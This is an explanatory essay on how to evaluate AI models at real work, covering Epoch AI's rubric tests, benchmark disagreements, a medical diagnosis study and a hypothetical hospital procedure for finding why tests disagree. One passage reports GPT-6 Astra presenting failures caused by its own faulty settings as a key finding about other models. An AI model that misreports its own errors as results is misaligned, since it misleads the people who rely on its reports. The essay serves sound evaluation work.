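For each task, Epoch AI had a rubric based on what it expects from an employee. A model's score was the percentage of rubric items its work met, and 100 per cent meant that Epoch AI would be happy to automate the task. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the lead, averaging 65 per cent. They add that Epoch AI would have rejected every piece of this work, or sent it back for revision, if a person had submitted it.

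Work that meets 65 per cent of the items can still be unusable if the missing items are the important ones. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A competent reviewer would reject the report for that mistake alone, however good the code was. Fable 5.1, when asked for a graphic in Epoch AI's style, included so much information that the chart was hard to read.

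The average rubric score can also change at a very different rate from the share of usable work. Suppose a task has 20 rubric items, and a model meets each one independently with probability *p*. The probability that it meets all 20 is *p*²⁰.

| Average rubric score | Work that meets every item |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.02% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

One misunderstanding can cause failures on several rubric items, so real items are not independent, and more pieces of work would be perfect than this table suggests. Even so, the last few points on a rubric can matter more to an employer than all the earlier ones.

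Epoch AI had also removed the simple task of making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable one on its first try most of the time. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Removing solved tasks keeps a test difficult but makes failure on the remaining tasks less informative. If Fable 5.1 had scored 100 per cent on the chart and all tasks counted equally, its average would have been about 68 per cent instead of 65. More importantly, it would have passed one task out of 12 instead of none out of 11. A measure of automation should keep counting the tasks that models have already mastered.

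The November update disagreed most clearly with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Hong (2026) tested six recent models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and found that none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the index. In the October test, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had both scored 65 per cent, and GPT-6 Astra was three points ahead on the index.

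Part of the explanation may be that the index counts abilities that Epoch AI's work rarely requires. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks the index down by subject. GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Fable 5.1 overall and set a record in mathematics, but was three points behind in software engineering. If GPT-6.2 Astra is similar, a tie on the index would overstate how well it builds data tools.

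Chance may also have contributed. If the November test again used 11 tasks, and the difference between the two models' scores had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the standard error of the average difference would be 25/√11, or 7.5 points. With so few tasks, the 95 per cent margin would be about 17 points, as large as the lead. If the standard deviation were only 15 points, the margin would be 10 and the lead would be fairly secure. Publishing the scores for each task lets readers do this calculation.

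*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports another test of professional work, which ranked the two models in the opposite order. On 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3 per cent and Fable 5.2 scored 16.4. If each task is scored pass or fail and the models' results are not paired by task, the margin of error on that difference is about seven points, so Fable 5.2 could easily be just as good. Safety filters also blocked both models from some tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. A second ranking in the paper leaves out those fields and gives partial credit in law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra still led, though Kan and colleagues also describe it as bad at software engineering. Together, the two tests support choosing Fable 5.2 for Epoch AI's work, but not the claim that it is better at professional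 work in general.

Hong's comments on the outputs explain more than the averages do. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level in analysing a data centre, so an organisation that required only that level would have recorded a success. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a good reason not to use them to grade this test.

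### Written cases and emergency-room patients

The two methods can also agree. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's o1-preview on written medical cases, including difficult ones published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model generally did better than physicians and older models. A later version of the paper added a test on the records of fewer than 80 randomly chosen patients from an emergency department in Boston.

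A model from the o1 series and two experienced physicians each suggested diagnoses using the information available at three points: when a patient arrived, after the emergency doctor's examination, and on admission to the hospital. Other physicians graded the suggestions without knowing who had made them. At arrival, when the least information was available, the model gave the right diagnosis or a very close one for about two thirds of patients, compared with roughly half for the two physicians. By admission, the model led the better physician by only a few percentage points.

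With so few patients, that lead could be partly luck, but the model's performance did not fall sharply between published cases and ordinary records. The two tests measured nearly the same ability, since in both the model read a description and suggested a diagnosis. The researchers also drew patients at random, so they couldn't choose ones that suited either side. The agreement doesn't extend to conversations with patients. In the randomised trial by Bean and colleagues, models that identified conditions well from written scenarios did little to help members of the public identify them.

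### Finding the cause of a disagreement

These comparisons point to six possible causes, and each calls for a different check.

| Cause | Example | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| The tests measure different abilities | An index that includes mathematics against work on graphics and reports | Turn the decisive point of a failed case into a short question and ask the model |
| One test has a stricter pass mark | Maintainers reject code that passes its tests | Have experts grade a random sample of grid answers by the standard they use for cases |
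| Elicitation differs | Ho's 30 to 60 minutes per task | Run both tests with the same tools, instructions and budget |
| Someone selected the cases | Epoch AI removes a task that models can do | Grade some randomly drawn cases too |
| Some items are bad | Tests that reject valid code | Have experts check the key wherever they disagree with it |
| Chance | A 17-point lead on a handful of tasks | Calculate the margin of error, then repeat the test or add cases |

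The hospital should first check whether chance explains the difference, because that needs no new data. Suppose the model scored 88 per cent on the questions, and the specialists chose 20 difficult patients and judged nine of its plans safe, or 45 per cent. The 95 per cent Wilson interval for the plans is 26 to 66 per cent, so chance can't explain the gap.

Next, the specialists grade 100 answers drawn at random from the grid, with the model's explanations, and accept only answers that they would consider safe and sound in a treatment plan. The results might be:

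| | Specialists accept | Specialists reject |
|---|---|---|
| Right according to the key | 76 | 12 |
| Wrong according to the key | 2 | 10 |

The specialists accept 78 per cent of the answers, while 88 per cent match the key. They should read the 12 answers they rejected that match the key (top right cell) to see whether the model reasoned badly or the key is wrong. For the two answers they accepted that don't match the key (bottom left), the key is probably wrong or too narrow.

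The team can then change one part of the test at a time until it arrives at the original case studies.

| Test | Pass rate | Likely cause of the drop |
|---|---|---|
| 600 questions, graded by the key | 88% | |
| 100 of the answers, graded by specialists | 78% | Stricter pass mark or bad items |
| Plans for 60 random patients, with the settings used for the questions | 60% | Different ability |
| Plans for the same 60 patients, with the settings used for the case studies | 55% | Different elicitation |
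| Plans for the 20 chosen patients, with those settings | 45% | Selected cases |

The size of each drop is uncertain. The fall from 78 to 60 per cent has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the difference between answering questions and writing plans is probably real. The last drop, from 55 to 45 per cent, has a margin of about 25 points and could be due to chance. The order of the changes may also matter, because extra computing time could help more with long plans than with short questions.

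Of the 60 plans in the third row, 24 are unsafe. For each, the team can ask the model a short question about the mistake, such as which of the patient's medicines interacts dangerously with clarithromycin. If the model answers 20 of the 24 correctly, it has most of the knowledge it needs but doesn't apply it when writing a plan. More questions of the same kind would not have revealed this. If it gets most wrong, the original grid probably left out the relevant drugs, and the hospital should add them.

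For the whole procedure, each specialist grades 120 new plans, which takes 30 hours at 15 minutes per plan. A hospital that only wants to decide whether to use the model now can stop after the first 60 plans, because a 60 per cent pass rate is too low whatever the cause.

### What each side can say for itself

Supporters of grids can point out that anyone with the questions can repeat the test on a new model under the same conditions. Nobody else can repeat Ho's test exactly, because passing depended on his own opinion of the work, and his standards may rise as models improve. A buyer also learns little from a small test about work it didn't include. Epoch AI's tasks come from one research organisation, whereas its index uses benchmarks from many developers. Critics of benchmarks often find METR's study useful, but METR says explicitly that people can still use benchmarks to compare models.

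Those who prefer small expert tests can reply that a repeatable measurement is of little use if it measures the wrong thing. A high rank doesn't show that the hospital can use a model safely, and a grid tests only for the mistakes its developers anticipated. Nobody would have written an answer key for a model that mistakes the effect of its own faulty settings for a discovery. An expert who reads the report will notice this error if they have enough time to check how the model ran the experiment.

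The most serious objection to these tests is that they may reflect one workplace's preferences. Epoch AI wants uncluttered charts, but another organisation might prefer more detail. A model can therefore lose marks for breaking an organisation's own rule, which an employee would learn in a week. Even people who work on the same software don't apply one fixed standard. The maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human-written fixes that their own projects had once accepted.

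An evaluator can measure the standard employees actually meet by mixing their old work in with the models' work, removing the names and grading everything with the same rubric. If the employees average 90 per cent, a model that scores 82 is 8 points below the real standard rather than 18. Experts from another organisation can also grade the same work. Faults that both groups would reject, such as invented footnotes, are a problem for almost any user, but a clearer instruction may be enough to fix a fault that only one group minds.
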